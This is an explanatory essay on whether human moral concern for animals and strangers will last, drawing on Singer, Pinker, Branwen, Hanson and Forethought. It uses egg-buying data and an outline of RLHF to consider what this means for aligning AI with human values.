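# Will human concern for animals and other people last, and what follows for AI alignment?

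## What it would mean for human concern to persist

Most people give some weight to the interests of strangers, and many give some to those of animals, though unevenly. Whether that concern will last is an old question in moral philosophy and history, and it now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers fit AI systems to human judgements about what is good, helpful or acceptable. Many plans for AI assume that people will keep caring about others or come to care more. An AI that faithfully serves human values should treat animals and distant people reasonably well if that assumption is right, but could help people neglect them if it is wrong.

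### Concern and the circle it covers

Moral concern means giving weight to another being's interests for that being's own sake. A farmer who keeps his hens healthy only because sick hens lay fewer eggs is concerned about his income, not the hens. Philosophers often describe the same idea in terms of the being's moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity as having moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. An animal has moral status if there is at least some moral reason to avoid its suffering, regardless of the effects on others. Moral concern is a fact about people, so it can come and go without changing whether a hen has moral status.

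The moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or society gives moral concern, with more weight given to those near the centre. In the second century the Stoic philosopher Hierocles, in extracts published with his *Elements of Ethics*, described each person as standing inside a series of circles that run from their own mind and body, through family and fellow citizens, to the whole human race. He urged people to draw the outer circles inward, but even the outermost did not include animals. According to *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021), the historian William Lecky argued in 1869 that the circle had widened over time to take in more individuals. Modern writers, including the philosopher Peter Singer, usually want to include every sentient being, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences such as pleasure or pain.

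Unlike a circle, human concern mostly has no sharp edge. Anthis and Paez describe something closer to a gradient in several dimensions, from wishing a being harm to caring about it more than about oneself. It therefore helps to ask separately who counts at all (breadth), how much they count (weight), and what people do about it (conduct). Someone might count hens but give a hen's pain a hundredth of the weight they give the same pain in a dog. Philosophers call this speciesism if species is the only reason for the difference.

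Even breadth is hard to measure. Anthis and Paez imagine a society that stops giving consideration to one group of 1,000 individuals and starts giving it to two groups of 100 each. The circle now includes one more group but 800 fewer individuals. Their definition covers only gross expansion, which occurs when some beings that used to get less than full consideration now get more. A circle can expand in this sense even if other beings drop out of it.

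### A shopper and a dozen eggs

A shopper may tell anyone who asks that hens matter and that farmers should not keep them in cages, yet buy the cheapest eggs, which come from caged hens. It doesn't follow that she is a hypocrite or that she never cared. Much of the evidence about moral concern shows a similar gap between what people say and what they do.

In November 2018 Californians voted on Proposition 12, a ban on selling eggs from caged hens. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched the votes in 18,837 precincts with supermarket scanner data. On average 62% of voters backed the ban, but only 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen. Because the figures compare areas, they cannot show that the same individuals voted one way and shopped the other. Lusk, in *Why Don't We Vote Like We Shop*, describes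 an experiment that compared each participant's choice of eggs with their own vote, and many people did shop differently from how they voted.

Vukina and colleagues explain the gap with a small model. Let λ be the amount, in dollars, by which the shopper minds each dozen eggs from caged hens, whoever buys it. Let N be the number of other people who buy such eggs, one dozen each. If she switches to cage-free eggs on her own, she pays $1.37 and the world contains one fewer caged dozen, so switching is worth it to her only if

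λ > 1.37.

If a ban passes, she pays the same $1.37, but all N + 1 caged dozens disappear. She gains from the ban whenever

λ > 1.37 / (N + 1).

If N = 1,000, for example, the threshold for supporting the ban falls to about 0.14 cents. A shopper who values avoiding each caged dozen at one cent will vote for the ban but keep buying caged eggs until it passes, even though her concern is the same when she votes as when she shops. Animal welfare is in this respect a public good, like clean air, because each buyer can leave the cost to others. Vukina and colleagues conclude that purchases are a poor measure of public support for animal welfare. In their data, the gap between votes and purchases was also wider where the price difference was larger, as the model predicts.

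The same arithmetic is a reason not to take the vote at face value. If one cent is enough to produce a yes, a large majority for the ban is evidence that many people care, but rather weak evidence that they care a lot. Not everyone who buys the cheap dozen is like the shopper, either. Caputo (2023) found that the largest group of US egg consumers, 55% of them, goes mainly by price and does not distinguish caged from cage-free. Others may care but be confused. Choices' *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails* raises the possibility that people misunderstand the production systems behind the labels.

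### Four things that "concern will persist" can mean

The plainest reading is a forecast that later generations, including the shopper's grandchildren, will also say that hens matter. Surveys that repeat the same question over decades provide evidence about this. The forecast is undemanding, since it could come true even if all the grandchildren buy eggs exactly as she does.

One might instead claim that people would keep their concern if they reflected on it. On this view, the shopper would still say that hens matter after visiting a laying shed, learning what biologists know about hens, and hearing the best arguments on each side, including the argument that species is a bad reason for discounting pain. No survey of actual opinion can settle whether she would, because she may never do any of these things. Her grandchildren might lose a concern that reflection would have supported because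 nobody made them think about it, or keep one out of habit that they would give up if they did think about it.

The claim may instead be that concern will survive changed incentives. At present the shopper can voice concern for hens without giving anything up. If her income halved, or if she had friends who mocked people for fussing over poultry, her concern might fade. Incentives could also move in the hens' favour, for instance if a good plant-based egg cost less than a real one. Some people will pay only a little more for the hens' sake. Caputo estimated that if conventional eggs left the US market and prices stayed as they were, the share of consumers choosing to buy no eggs would rise by 20 percentage points.

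The most demanding claim is that concern will govern what people do, and only what people do affects the hens. In a 2017 survey that Anthis and Paez cite, around 87% of US adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet about 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed near 5 or 6% since 1999. Conduct can also improve without any change in concern. Proposition 12's rules took effect in California in January 2022, so any eggs the shopper bought there would now be cage-free, however much or little she cared about hens.

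People arguing about the future of concern often confuse these claims. A poll in which young people express more sympathy for animals than their parents did supports the forecast about generations. It gives little reason to think the sympathy would survive a recession, and it doesn't establish how animals in farm sheds are treated.

### Three ways for concern to end

Suppose that in fifty years nobody thinks about hens. This could happen in at least three ways, and they call for different responses.

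The value itself may change. In that case, the shopper's descendants know that caged hens suffer but no longer see this as a reason to act, so more information about hens would not restore their concern.

Alternatively, a factual belief may change while the value stays the same. If the shopper comes to think that hens feel nothing, she will stop worrying about cages but still hold that suffering matters wherever it occurs. Better evidence could restore her concern. Such beliefs do change, even within a lifetime. Anthis and Paez recall that the zoologist Donald Griffin was widely dismissed around 1981 for even raising the topic of animal awareness; in 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not unique in having the neural machinery that generates consciousness. That shift favoured animals, but a later one could work against them, and for some kinds of being it might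 be correct.

People may also stop acting on their concern because doing so has become too expensive. A shopper might still believe that hens suffer and still care, but find that a dozen cage-free eggs now costs a day's wages. The remedy is a cheaper alternative or a law that spreads the cost, because moral argument won't help someone who already agrees.

These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside because the shopper buys the same carton of eggs in each. One can also lead to another. For example, a person who finds it expensive to care about hens has a motive to believe that hens feel little. Anyone who infers values from behaviour faces this problem, including anyone who trains an AI on behaviour.

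### Value drift and moral progress

Value drift is change in what a person or society values, whether or not the change is an improvement. Moral progress is value change that is an improvement by some stated standard. Observation alone can in principle establish drift, but establishing progress also requires that standard.

If by 2100 people have stopped caring about hens but care far more than they do now about human strangers, everyone can agree that values have drifted. Someone who judges by the welfare of all sentient beings may well count the change as a loss, because domestic animals, most of them chickens and fish, outnumber humans by more than ten to one on Anthis and Paez's figures. Someone who thinks morality concerns what human beings owe each other will count it as a gain. More facts about the year 2100 need not resolve the dispute. For the same reason, Anthis and Paez define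 an expanding circle in a way that doesn't imply approval, so a person can accept that the circle has expanded and think the expansion a mistake. They argue separately that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent.

Defining "better" as "closer to what we value now" makes it useless for judging moral change. By that definition, history is bound to look like progress because it led to our current values, and any future departure from them is bound to look like decline. A Roman who enjoyed gladiatorial shows could have used the same test to conclude that history had progressed towards his values and that giving up the shows would be a decline.

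### How a language model takes on human judgements

Value alignment means making an AI system act on the values it is meant to serve. This definition doesn't specify whose values those are, at what date, or what counts as evidence of them. A system would infer that hens matter to the shopper if it relied on what she says, but that they matter less to her than $1.37 per dozen eggs if it relied on what she buys.

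The systems most people meet are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A widely used way of fitting them to human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline it works like this:

1. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, from which it picks up grammar, facts and a great many human attitudes, some of them ugly.
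2. People write examples of good answers to requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
3. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and human raters mark which they prefer.
4. The developers fit a second model to those ratings. This reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people would approve.
5. The language model then produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

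In the standard version of step 4, the developers choose the scores r so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. If A leads by one point, about 73% of raters would prefer it, and if it leads by two points, about 88% would. Developers vary the method, and some now have another AI supply part of the ratings using written principles, but people still choose the principles.

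If the shopper were one of the raters, she might prefer an answer that says the suffering of hens matters. But when a user asks for the cheapest breakfast for a family of four, she might prefer a brisk answer that recommends cheap eggs to a longer one that mentions cages. If most raters shared her preferences, the trained model might end up much like her, affirming that hens matter when someone raises the subject and leaving them out otherwise. Her ratings would not record her reasons. She might not care about hens, might think they feel little, or might be short of money, and the reward model would be trained on the same rating in each case.

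The ratings also reflect what raters thought at a particular time. If raters in 2040 see things differently, developers who are willing and able can collect new judgements and train again. Value lock-in happens when such revision is no longer feasible on a large scale, because one set of values has become very hard to change for a very long time. Those values could include concern for hens or indifference to them. People who expect concern to grow will therefore fear an early lock-in, while people who expect it to fade may be tempted by one.

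Can anyone rely on human concern for animals and other people to last, and in which of the four senses? If nobody can, what should the designers of AI systems do?

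## Reasons to expect concern to last and widen

The best-known argument that moral concern will widen is based mainly on the human ability to reason. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, accepts that human kindness began as an evolved habit of helping relatives and returning favours, which other social animals share, but he thinks reasoning then changed it. He compares beginning to reason to stepping onto an escalator that leads upward and out of sight, because nobody can tell beforehand where an argument will end. People who kept tallies by cutting notches in a stick had no idea that counting would lead to square roots and differential calculus. Singer thinks the habit of giving reasons similarly leads to concern for strangers, and then for animals.

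### Singer's argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the premise that people have to justify their conduct to each other. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without explaining herself, but a woman who takes nuts that others in her tribe have gathered, and lets nobody take hers, will have to say why the two cases differ. Singer admits that the example is artificial, since early societies probably relied more on custom than on argument. Still, the premise is hard to deny for any group whose members talk to and depend on one another.

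The justification must also be one that the whole group could accept, so "it benefits me" isn't enough. If the woman says that her skill as a warrior entitles her to more nuts, then anyone who fights as well is entitled to as many, and she will be entitled to fewer when she grows old. This limits what people can justify, but only loosely. Singer concedes that a rule can treat all warriors alike and all women alike and still oppress the women.

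He therefore needs a stronger premise, that an impartial decision gives equal weight to the similar interests of everyone it affects. To apply it, a person imagines living each affected life in turn and asks which decision they would then prefer. In 1981 Singer defended this premise by rejecting the alternatives. He argued that anyone who proposes a different principle is either voicing a personal preference, which should be weighed with everyone else's, or claiming to know a moral truth that holds independently of anyone's interests. He found the idea of such a truth too mysterious to believe.

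He withdrew that defence in a 2011 afterword. "My interests matter no more than yours" is itself a moral claim, so someone who denies that moral claims can be true cannot consistently keep it. Impartiality also doesn't require anyone to add up interests. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to push a stranger to his death, even to save several people including herself, is plainly not favouring herself. Withdrawing the defence weakens the case for giving everyone equal weight more than it weakens the case for giving everyone some weight.

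The last two premises extend concern to more beings. If "it benefits me" is not a reason, then "it benefits my tribe" and "it benefits my species" look no better. Singer limits concern to sentient beings because when we imagine ourselves in the place of a felled tree, there is no experience to imagine. He asks for equal weight only for similar interests. A mouse has no education or future plans to lose, but its pain counts as much as the same pain in a human.

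### Whether impartial reasoning can stop at the group

Singer himself raises the objection that a group often does better by ignoring outsiders, so its members might demand impartiality among themselves and forbid it towards everyone else. The biblical law that protected Israelites from permanent slavery let them buy foreigners as slaves for life, and an Israelite could recommend it to other Israelites without favouring anyone in the group. Singer replies that people may start giving reasons because they live in groups, but what follows from a reason doesn't depend on why they started. Someone who rejects "because it benefits me" as a justification but accepts "because it benefits my society" has to explain the difference.

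This works against crude tribalism. But a more careful opponent can consistently say that everyone, Canaanites as well as Israelites, may put their own society first. Singer himself allows people special duties to their kin, as long as others may do the same for theirs. To rule out the equivalent principle for nations or species, he needs the premise of equal weight, but he has given up his original defence of it.

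Among humans, though, the careful position carries a risk. Someone who says that nations may ignore foreigners must accept that foreigners may ignore him, and they may be able to do so. Ignoring hens carries no such risk. Hens also can't ask for a justification, which is how the argument began. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly argues that many excluded groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading, none of which chickens can do. The social pressure that drove earlier widening therefore mostly disappears at the boundary of the species, leaving only the discomfort some people feel at drawing an arbitrary line.

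People have often extended concern beyond their own group. In much of Europe, the state once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. France's revolutionary assembly abolished the practice in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. The Napoleonic code soon restored it for citizens of countries that did not reciprocate, but France abolished it for them too in 1819. Singer also points out that versions of the golden rule appear in the Mahabharata and in the teachings of Confucius, Rabbi Hillel and Jesus, which would be surprising if ethics were only an evolved habit of helping one's own. These examples are much stronger evidence that concern can widen from tribe to humanity than that it can widen to animals such as hens.

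Singer also argues that if concern for strangers comes from reasoning, it can last, because the ability to reason is too useful to lose. The sociologist Edward Westermarck had explained the widening circle of concern by the growth of benevolent feeling as communities grew larger. Singer accepts that larger communities helped, but says that natural selection should have eliminated a mere feeling that made people worse off by leading them to help strangers. His argument assumes that people can't easily have the ability to reason without the concern for strangers, and he acknowledges the difficulty. Swindlers often reason brilliantly, and about 94% of people in Britain did not give blood to the National Blood Transfusion Service, though presumably most could see the case for it.

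Singer argues that people dislike inconsistency and want to act on the principles they profess. But a person can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. A shopper who dotes on her dog and buys eggs from caged hens could start caring about hens, persuade herself that hens feel nothing, or stop thinking about the matter. Singer's argument therefore supports the claim that people would extend their concern if they reflected honestly more than the claim that they will act on that concern.

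### Pinker's causes

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over history, and that many of the declines were too fast for natural selection to explain. According to Hendrickson's (2013) review of the book, Pinker credits four human faculties (empathy, self-control, the moral sense and reason), which do little without a push from outside forces. These forces are commerce, "feminization", cosmopolitanism, the state's power to deter violence, and an "escalator of reason" like Singer's.

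Trade makes distant people worth more alive than dead. Reading and travel encourage people to see from the point of view of someone unlike themselves, which may lead to sympathy. Reasoning then turns particular sympathies into general principles until, as Crawford (2017) summarises the idea, people see all humans as having equal rights. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) also credits artists with expanding sympathy, activists with changing repressive norms, and institutions with carrying their efforts forward. Some critics blame the Enlightenment for slavery and genocide. Pinker replies in *Enlightenment Wars* that both are as old as civilisation and that people singled them out only during the Enlightenment.

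Pinker's account has an advantage over Singer's because it doesn't require anyone to follow an argument to its end. A reader moved by a novel may come to oppose cruel punishments without holding any view about impartiality. But the causes arrived together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Crawford says that people become less violent as they get smarter, richer and freer, and treats these changes as one intertwined story.

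Whether literacy or commerce widened people's concern for one another matters a great deal for animals. Literacy might help hens, because a writer can lead readers to imagine a hen's life. Commerce gives merchants a reason to keep their customers alive, but it gives poultry companies a reason to breed chickens for slaughter. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it grew over a century in which education and trade spread.

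Forethought raises a broader doubt about whether the trend will continue. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, finds that values shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" and from "survival" to "self-expression" as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based economies. This shift could reflect growing wisdom, but it could also reflect one large, accidental wave of liberal ideas, economies that reward liberal attitudes, or countries conforming in order to trade and avoid war. If liberal attitudes spread because they were economically useful, the trend might not survive in a world where AI does the work and human labour has no economic value.

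### Whether better-informed people would agree

Some optimists rely less on history than on the prediction that people will agree more if they know more and think for longer. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to align AI with what humanity would want under such conditions, depends on some version of this prediction. The argument is fairly strong. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an accurate forecast would settle their disagreement. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Advanced AI could help with both. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human beings doing philosophy are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If so, better thinkers might settle questions that people have failed to answer for centuries.

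*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) contains the most developed essays in the current debate about this argument. It gives three reasons not to be persuaded by the agreement that already exists. First, nearly everyone values health and wealth, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree about means may still disagree about ends. Second, people conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious practice until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Third, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they chose, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

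Correcting people's factual beliefs may also help hens less than an optimist would hope, because most US adults already accept that farmed animals feel pain and still eat them.

Forethought sets a very high standard for success, however. It asks whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it, and it claims that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available. By that standard, two people who agree that all cruelty is wrong could still fail to converge because they disagree about which kind of happiness to fill distant galaxies with. Keeping hens inside the moral circle requires much less precise agreement. Someone can accept nearly everything Forethought says against convergence and still expect reflective people to agree that a hen's pain matters to some degree.

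### Convergence with and without moral truth

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, people who reflect have moral truths to converge on. Singer tells how the philosopher Thomas Hobbes came across a theorem in Euclid and swore that it was impossible, then traced the proof back to axioms he couldn't reject. If a hen's pain is bad whatever anyone thinks, careful thinkers who start with very different views should tend to discover that it is.

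By 2011 Singer had moved towards this position. He drew on Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who thought a few moral axioms were as clear as those of mathematics. One is that each person is bound to give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, unless it is smaller or harder to secure. Singer also drew on Derek Parfit, who argued that some truths about reasons are neither true by definition nor learned by observation. For example, anyone who knows that an argument is valid and its premises are true has decisive reason to accept its conclusion.

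Realism makes agreement on the truth more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the truth favours animals or that people will act on it. Singer imagines someone with the first signs of toothache, about to spend a month on an island without dentists. She has a reason to see a dentist today even if all she wants at that moment is to avoid discomfort. In the same way, people could recognise a reason to spare hens and feel no inclination to do it. Forethought argues that trouble arises whether or not moral beliefs motivate. If they do, people may avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices, much as they avoid lectures about charity. If they don't, everyone may agree on the truth without changing how they act.

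Without moral realism, people's views have less to converge on. On the simplest subjectivist view, one outcome is better than another if and only if the speaker prefers it, so "accurate" convergence would require everyone else to adopt the speaker's preferences. A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to what she would prefer after ideal reflection. But people can reflect in different ways, because they must decide how far to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far to let an argument move them from their present views. Forethought concludes that people who make these choices differently have no reason to reach the same views.

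Still, human nature gives almost everyone some dislike of suffering in at least some other beings. Better information and fewer mistakes would build on that, so it's reasonable to expect wide agreement against pointless cruelty. They are much less likely to settle how much a hen's pain matters compared with a human's convenience. A person who starts with strong loyalty to her own species, and reflects in a way that protects it, could keep that loyalty without making any mistake. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject the whole idea of deferring to a more reflective self, or would find that self alien and not want its advice.

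### How little concern a rich society needs

Perhaps people don't need to agree. If they become rich enough, even weak concern might be sufficient, because they would barely notice the cost of sparing others.

The shopper who would pay one cent to avoid a caged dozen, but not the extra $1.37, shows how this could work. Suppose she earns $50,000 a year and that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. With no change in her concern, the amount she is willing to pay then rises in proportion to her income:

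willingness to pay = $0.01 × (income / $50,000).

It passes $1.37 when her income passes $6.85 million (137 × $50,000). Above that income, she buys cage-free eggs without a law or a moral argument, if the price difference stays the same.

If everyone became a thousand times richer, with an income of $50 million, and spent 1% of it on others, each person would spend $500,000 a year on others. A household that eats 24 dozen eggs a year would pay about $33 more for cage-free ones, so one person's $500,000 would cover the difference for roughly 15,000 households. People this rich could afford to end a great deal of suffering without being especially kind, since they would still keep 99% of their income for themselves.

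Forethought considers a bolder version of the argument, in which the rich eventually give nearly everything away. Spending on oneself brings rapidly diminishing returns, while spending on others may not, because there is usually another being to help. Let c be what a person spends on herself and g what she gives, both in dollars, and suppose that she maximises

ln(c) + g / 1,000,000.

When she spends c dollars on herself, one more dollar of that spending adds 1/c to her utility, while one more dollar given away adds 1/1,000,000. She therefore keeps the first $1 million and gives away the rest. With $50,000, she gives nothing; with $2 million, she gives half; and with $100 million, she gives 99%.

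Actual billionaires don't behave like this. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wants also have no obvious limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival. This is decent evidence against the bold version but not against the modest one, since 6% is more than 1%. The modest version is weak in a different way, because people spend on the others they happen to care about. Money given to hospitals doesn't help hens, and someone who gives hens no weight will spend nothing on them at any income.

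Trade could help beings that most people neglect. A small group that cared intensely about them could offer an indifferent majority resources in exchange for treating them well, and the majority would accept a small amount if good treatment required little sacrifice. Arguments like this helped make MacAskill more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%. But bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does.

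Caring people might also come to control a larger share of wealth. The researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that people who care about what comes after them will have an outsized influence on it. Someone who reinvests all of a 5% annual return will turn $1 into about $131 in a century, while someone who spends half of the return each year will end up with about $12. Forethought replies that selfish or fanatical people can be patient too, and that people may make the decisive choices long before compound growth has much effect. *Should we expect the future to be good*, which examines Christiano's argument premise by premise, concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future.

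### When people want the thing that does the harm

The argument from cheap altruism assumes that people harm others to save money. A shopper who buys caged eggs because they are cheap doesn't want the hens caged, and she will pay to get rid of the cages once the price seems trivial. The argument fails when people want something that itself involves the harm.

Suppose a man wants meat from an animal that has lived and died, and doesn't accept meat grown from cells as a substitute. On $50,000 a year, he would pay one cent to spare the animal and five cents to eat it. If he becomes a thousand times richer, he will pay $10 to spare it and $50 to eat it. Both amounts have grown in proportion, so he makes the same choice. Wealth helps people who lack the money to act on their concern, but this man eats the animal because his desire for meat outweighs his concern. He would choose differently only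 if his concern grew stronger or his desire grew weaker.

How serious this is depends on how many people are like him. Someone who only wants the taste will be happy with a good enough copy. If one person in a hundred insisted on meat from real animals and ate as much of it as people do now, the number of farmed animals would fall by about 99%. People who care more could also pay some of the holdouts to stop eating it. There is also a limit to how much meat a person can eat, so someone who becomes a thousand times richer can't eat a thousand times more.

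A love of wild nature has no such limit. Wild animals suffer from hunger, parasites and predators, and many people value wilderness because nobody manages it. They would see a programme to feed or treat the animals as damage to what they love, however little it cost, and many of those opposed would be people who care about animals. A very rich society might create new wilderness on a vast scale, perhaps on other planets. If it spent 1% of its resources on relieving suffering and 3% on wilderness, it could easily add more suffering than it relieved. Whether it would depends on how much of a typical wild animal's life is bad, which is disputed.

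## Reasons to expect that concern may fade

A history of moral concern can look like steady expansion because it omits the beings that people stopped caring about. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen raises this objection to the expanding circle that Singer and others describe. Branwen argues that believers in progress count a gain when people start caring about a new group but no loss when people stop caring about an old one, because they say its members never existed or never mattered. Branwen asks whether "shifting circle" would be a better name.

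### Beings that have lost standing

Branwen's main example of fading concern is the gods. In Herodotus's *Histories*, Pan meets a messenger on the road and complains that the man's city has neglected its sacrifices to the god. The legislature listens respectfully to the messenger's report and makes amends, which no modern parliament would do. Greek gods also owned artworks, food and slaves, and cities consulted oracles on matters of state.

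Concern for the dead has also faded. William of Wykeham, a bishop, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 chiefly so that people would pray for his soul. He paid for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep only them if its income failed. Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, reports in a passage Branwen quotes that it now has one chaplain and no clerks, and offers two prayers a year for its founder. English common law also forbids most attempts to tie up property for ever, whatever the owner wanted.

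Some animals, especially snakes, were sacred because of their link to a god, and they lost that protection when people stopped believing in the link. Branwen wonders what would happen to India's cows if the country gave up Hinduism. Medieval courts tried rats and insects, and sometimes acquitted them.

Opinion about fetuses and infants has moved back and forth. Rome's early law code, the Twelve Tables, ordered fathers to kill badly deformed newborns. Imperial Rome seems to have banned infanticide, to little effect. Early Christians condemned infanticide but apparently permitted abortion. Most churches later opposed both, and many countries now allow abortion. Anyone who believes a fetus has the same standing as a child must regard the present as a disaster. Pinker concedes, in a passage Branwen reproduces, that if abortion counts as violence, the West has made no progress in its treatment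 of children.

Judicial torture has also come and gone. Some northern European peoples used little of it before Roman rule and much more under it. They returned to juries and fines after Rome fell, resumed torture when states revived Roman law, and later abandoned it again. Branwen doubts that prison is much of an improvement. For 2008, the US Justice Department at first counted 935 confirmed instances of sexual abuse in detention, and later estimated 216,000 victims. Early American Quakers gave up a plan for prisons built around solitary confinement because isolation harmed the inmates, but American prisons now hold tens of thousands of people in solitary.

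### Changed beliefs about what exists

Branwen anticipates the obvious objection that ceasing to believe in Pan is different from ceasing to care about a being one knows to exist. The reply quotes the Christian writer C. S. Lewis. In *Mere Christianity* (1952), Lewis recalled a man telling him that the English were morally worse three hundred years ago because they put witches to death. Lewis answered that modern people spare witches only because they don't believe in them. If they thought that some of their neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using his powers to kill people, they would want those neighbours executed. Lewis added that nobody would call a man humane for putting away his mousetraps because he thought the house had no mice.

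Branwen uses the example to argue that ending witch trials was not a moral gain, since it did not widen anybody's concern. But the same reasoning undermines his largest example of moral loss, since neglecting Pan is not a moral decline if nobody believes in him. Lewis was arguing that moral principles differ less between societies than people suppose, which is a reason to expect concern to be stable. He probably overstated the similarity. Many people now oppose executing murderers, so some would presumably oppose executing witches even if they believed in them.

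It is also doubtful that the Greeks cared about their gods for the gods' own sake. Branwen himself describes sacrifices as a way of bribing oracles. A city that feeds Pan to stay on good terms with him is like the farmer who keeps his hens healthy for their eggs.

Branwen's better point is that believers ignore their gods' wishes too, and atheists are a small minority in almost every country. In the Acts of the Apostles, a couple sell some land, secretly keep part of the price from the church, and fall dead when Peter exposes them. Yet no Christian society has made it a crime to keep some of one's money. Perhaps such believers only half believe, in which case their beliefs have changed. Or perhaps they still believe but no longer act on it, like a shopper who says that hens matter and buys the cheapest eggs. The second possibility should worry anyone who hopes that people will act on the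 concern they profess.

Someone who counts only concern for sentient beings can remove the gods, the dead and probably early fetuses from Branwen's list. This is fair if they set the standard beforehand and don't count the end of witch-hunting as a widening of concern. The remaining cases are harder to dismiss. Nobody doubts that prisoners exist and can suffer, and the return of judicial torture shows that a society can give up a protection for such beings after centuries. The sacred animals were also real. When people stopped believing in the gods, they lost their reason to protect snakes without ever having to decide that snakes didn't matter.

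Wykeham's case is also troubling because his college has betrayed him by his own standard, even though it has wronged nobody by the standard of sentience. He left money and written instructions, and he presumably felt as sure about purgatory as any animal advocate now feels about hens.

### If moral progress is predictable

Some advocates tell people to give up meat because future generations will condemn eating it. Branwen is puzzled that people who can foresee this judgment don't already share it, since someone who knows that a coin will land tails doesn't guess heads and wait to be corrected.

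The economist Robin Hanson gives a sharper version in *Testing Moral Progress*, a reply to the philosopher Michael Huemer. Someone who learns rationally from a stream of evidence cannot expect to change her mind in a known direction, so her opinions over time should look like a random walk. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that a hen's pain matters as much as the same pain in a dog, and is about to read a book on the subject. If she thinks it equally likely to leave her at 80% or at 40%, the average is 60% and all is well. If she thinks it equally likely to leave her at 80% or at 60%, the average is 70%, and she should be 70% confident before she opens it. In general,

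confidence now = expected confidence later.

Yet moral attitudes have recently moved in steady trends. Hanson concludes that something other than learning is responsible, and he suggests wealth. National values differ mainly along two factors, one of which rises as countries get richer and jumps when their wealth jumps. He adds that if people were discovering moral truths, they would learn them from each other across borders, so discovery couldn't explain why rich and poor countries hold different values at the same time.

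But the rule about confidence applies to a single ideal reasoner, not to a society. Suppose that 30% of people have accepted an argument for sparing hens, and that it persuades another 2% of the population each year. Anyone can predict that half the population will accept it in ten years, even if no individual can predict a change in their own mind. Branwen himself gives a similar answer, suggesting that the young may see what their elders are too set in their ways to accept. Changes in conduct are even easier to predict because conduct often lags behind belief, as when Thomas Jefferson foresaw the end of slavery but kept his slaves.

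*Predicting Future Morality* suggests another kind of lag, in which morality changes after circumstances do, as when the sexual revolution followed the contraceptive pill. This makes moral change predictable. But if people come to condemn meat only because technology has made it easy to do without, their opinion will be poor evidence of what we owe hens, and it might reverse if circumstances changed back.

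### Values that spread

Hanson has a more general reason for pessimism, which doesn't depend on how anyone reads the past. He set it out in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) and more fully in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Its premises are roughly these:

1. Lineages differ in their values, and children tend to take on the values of the lineage they belong to, through genes, upbringing or both.
2. Some values lead people to have more surviving descendants than others do.
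3. No authority controls who reproduces, and the competition goes on for a very long time.

It follows that most people in the distant future will have whatever values produced the most descendants, whether or not those values benefit anyone else. Hanson goes further and predicts that our descendants will know that they value having more descendants. A mind that represents this goal directly could pursue it in new surroundings, where a mix of inherited feelings might fail to serve it. He thinks this holds for artificial descendants as well as biological ones.

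Even a small reproductive disadvantage is enough to make concern for outsiders fade if it lasts. Suppose half of a population cares about outsiders and the other half doesn't, and that caring reduces a lineage's descendants by 1% in each generation. After t generations, the ratio of carers to others is 0.99^t. After 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, the ratio is about 0.37, so carers make up 27% of the population. After 1,000 generations, there is one carer for every 23,000 others. Hanson's example is a person who builds a useful bridge for everyone but has fewer descendants as a result, which leaves fewer people who would build bridges later.

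Our time looks like an exception to this logic because wealth has recently grown faster than population, which lets people act against their reproductive interests. Such growth can't continue indefinitely. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Hanson expects that population will eventually catch up and most people will live near subsistence, though he thinks they will be basically happy. He also believes that people evolved to spend more on charity and morals in good times because the allies and reputation they gained would help them later. If so, some of today's generosity depends on prosperity and would shrink if prosperity did.

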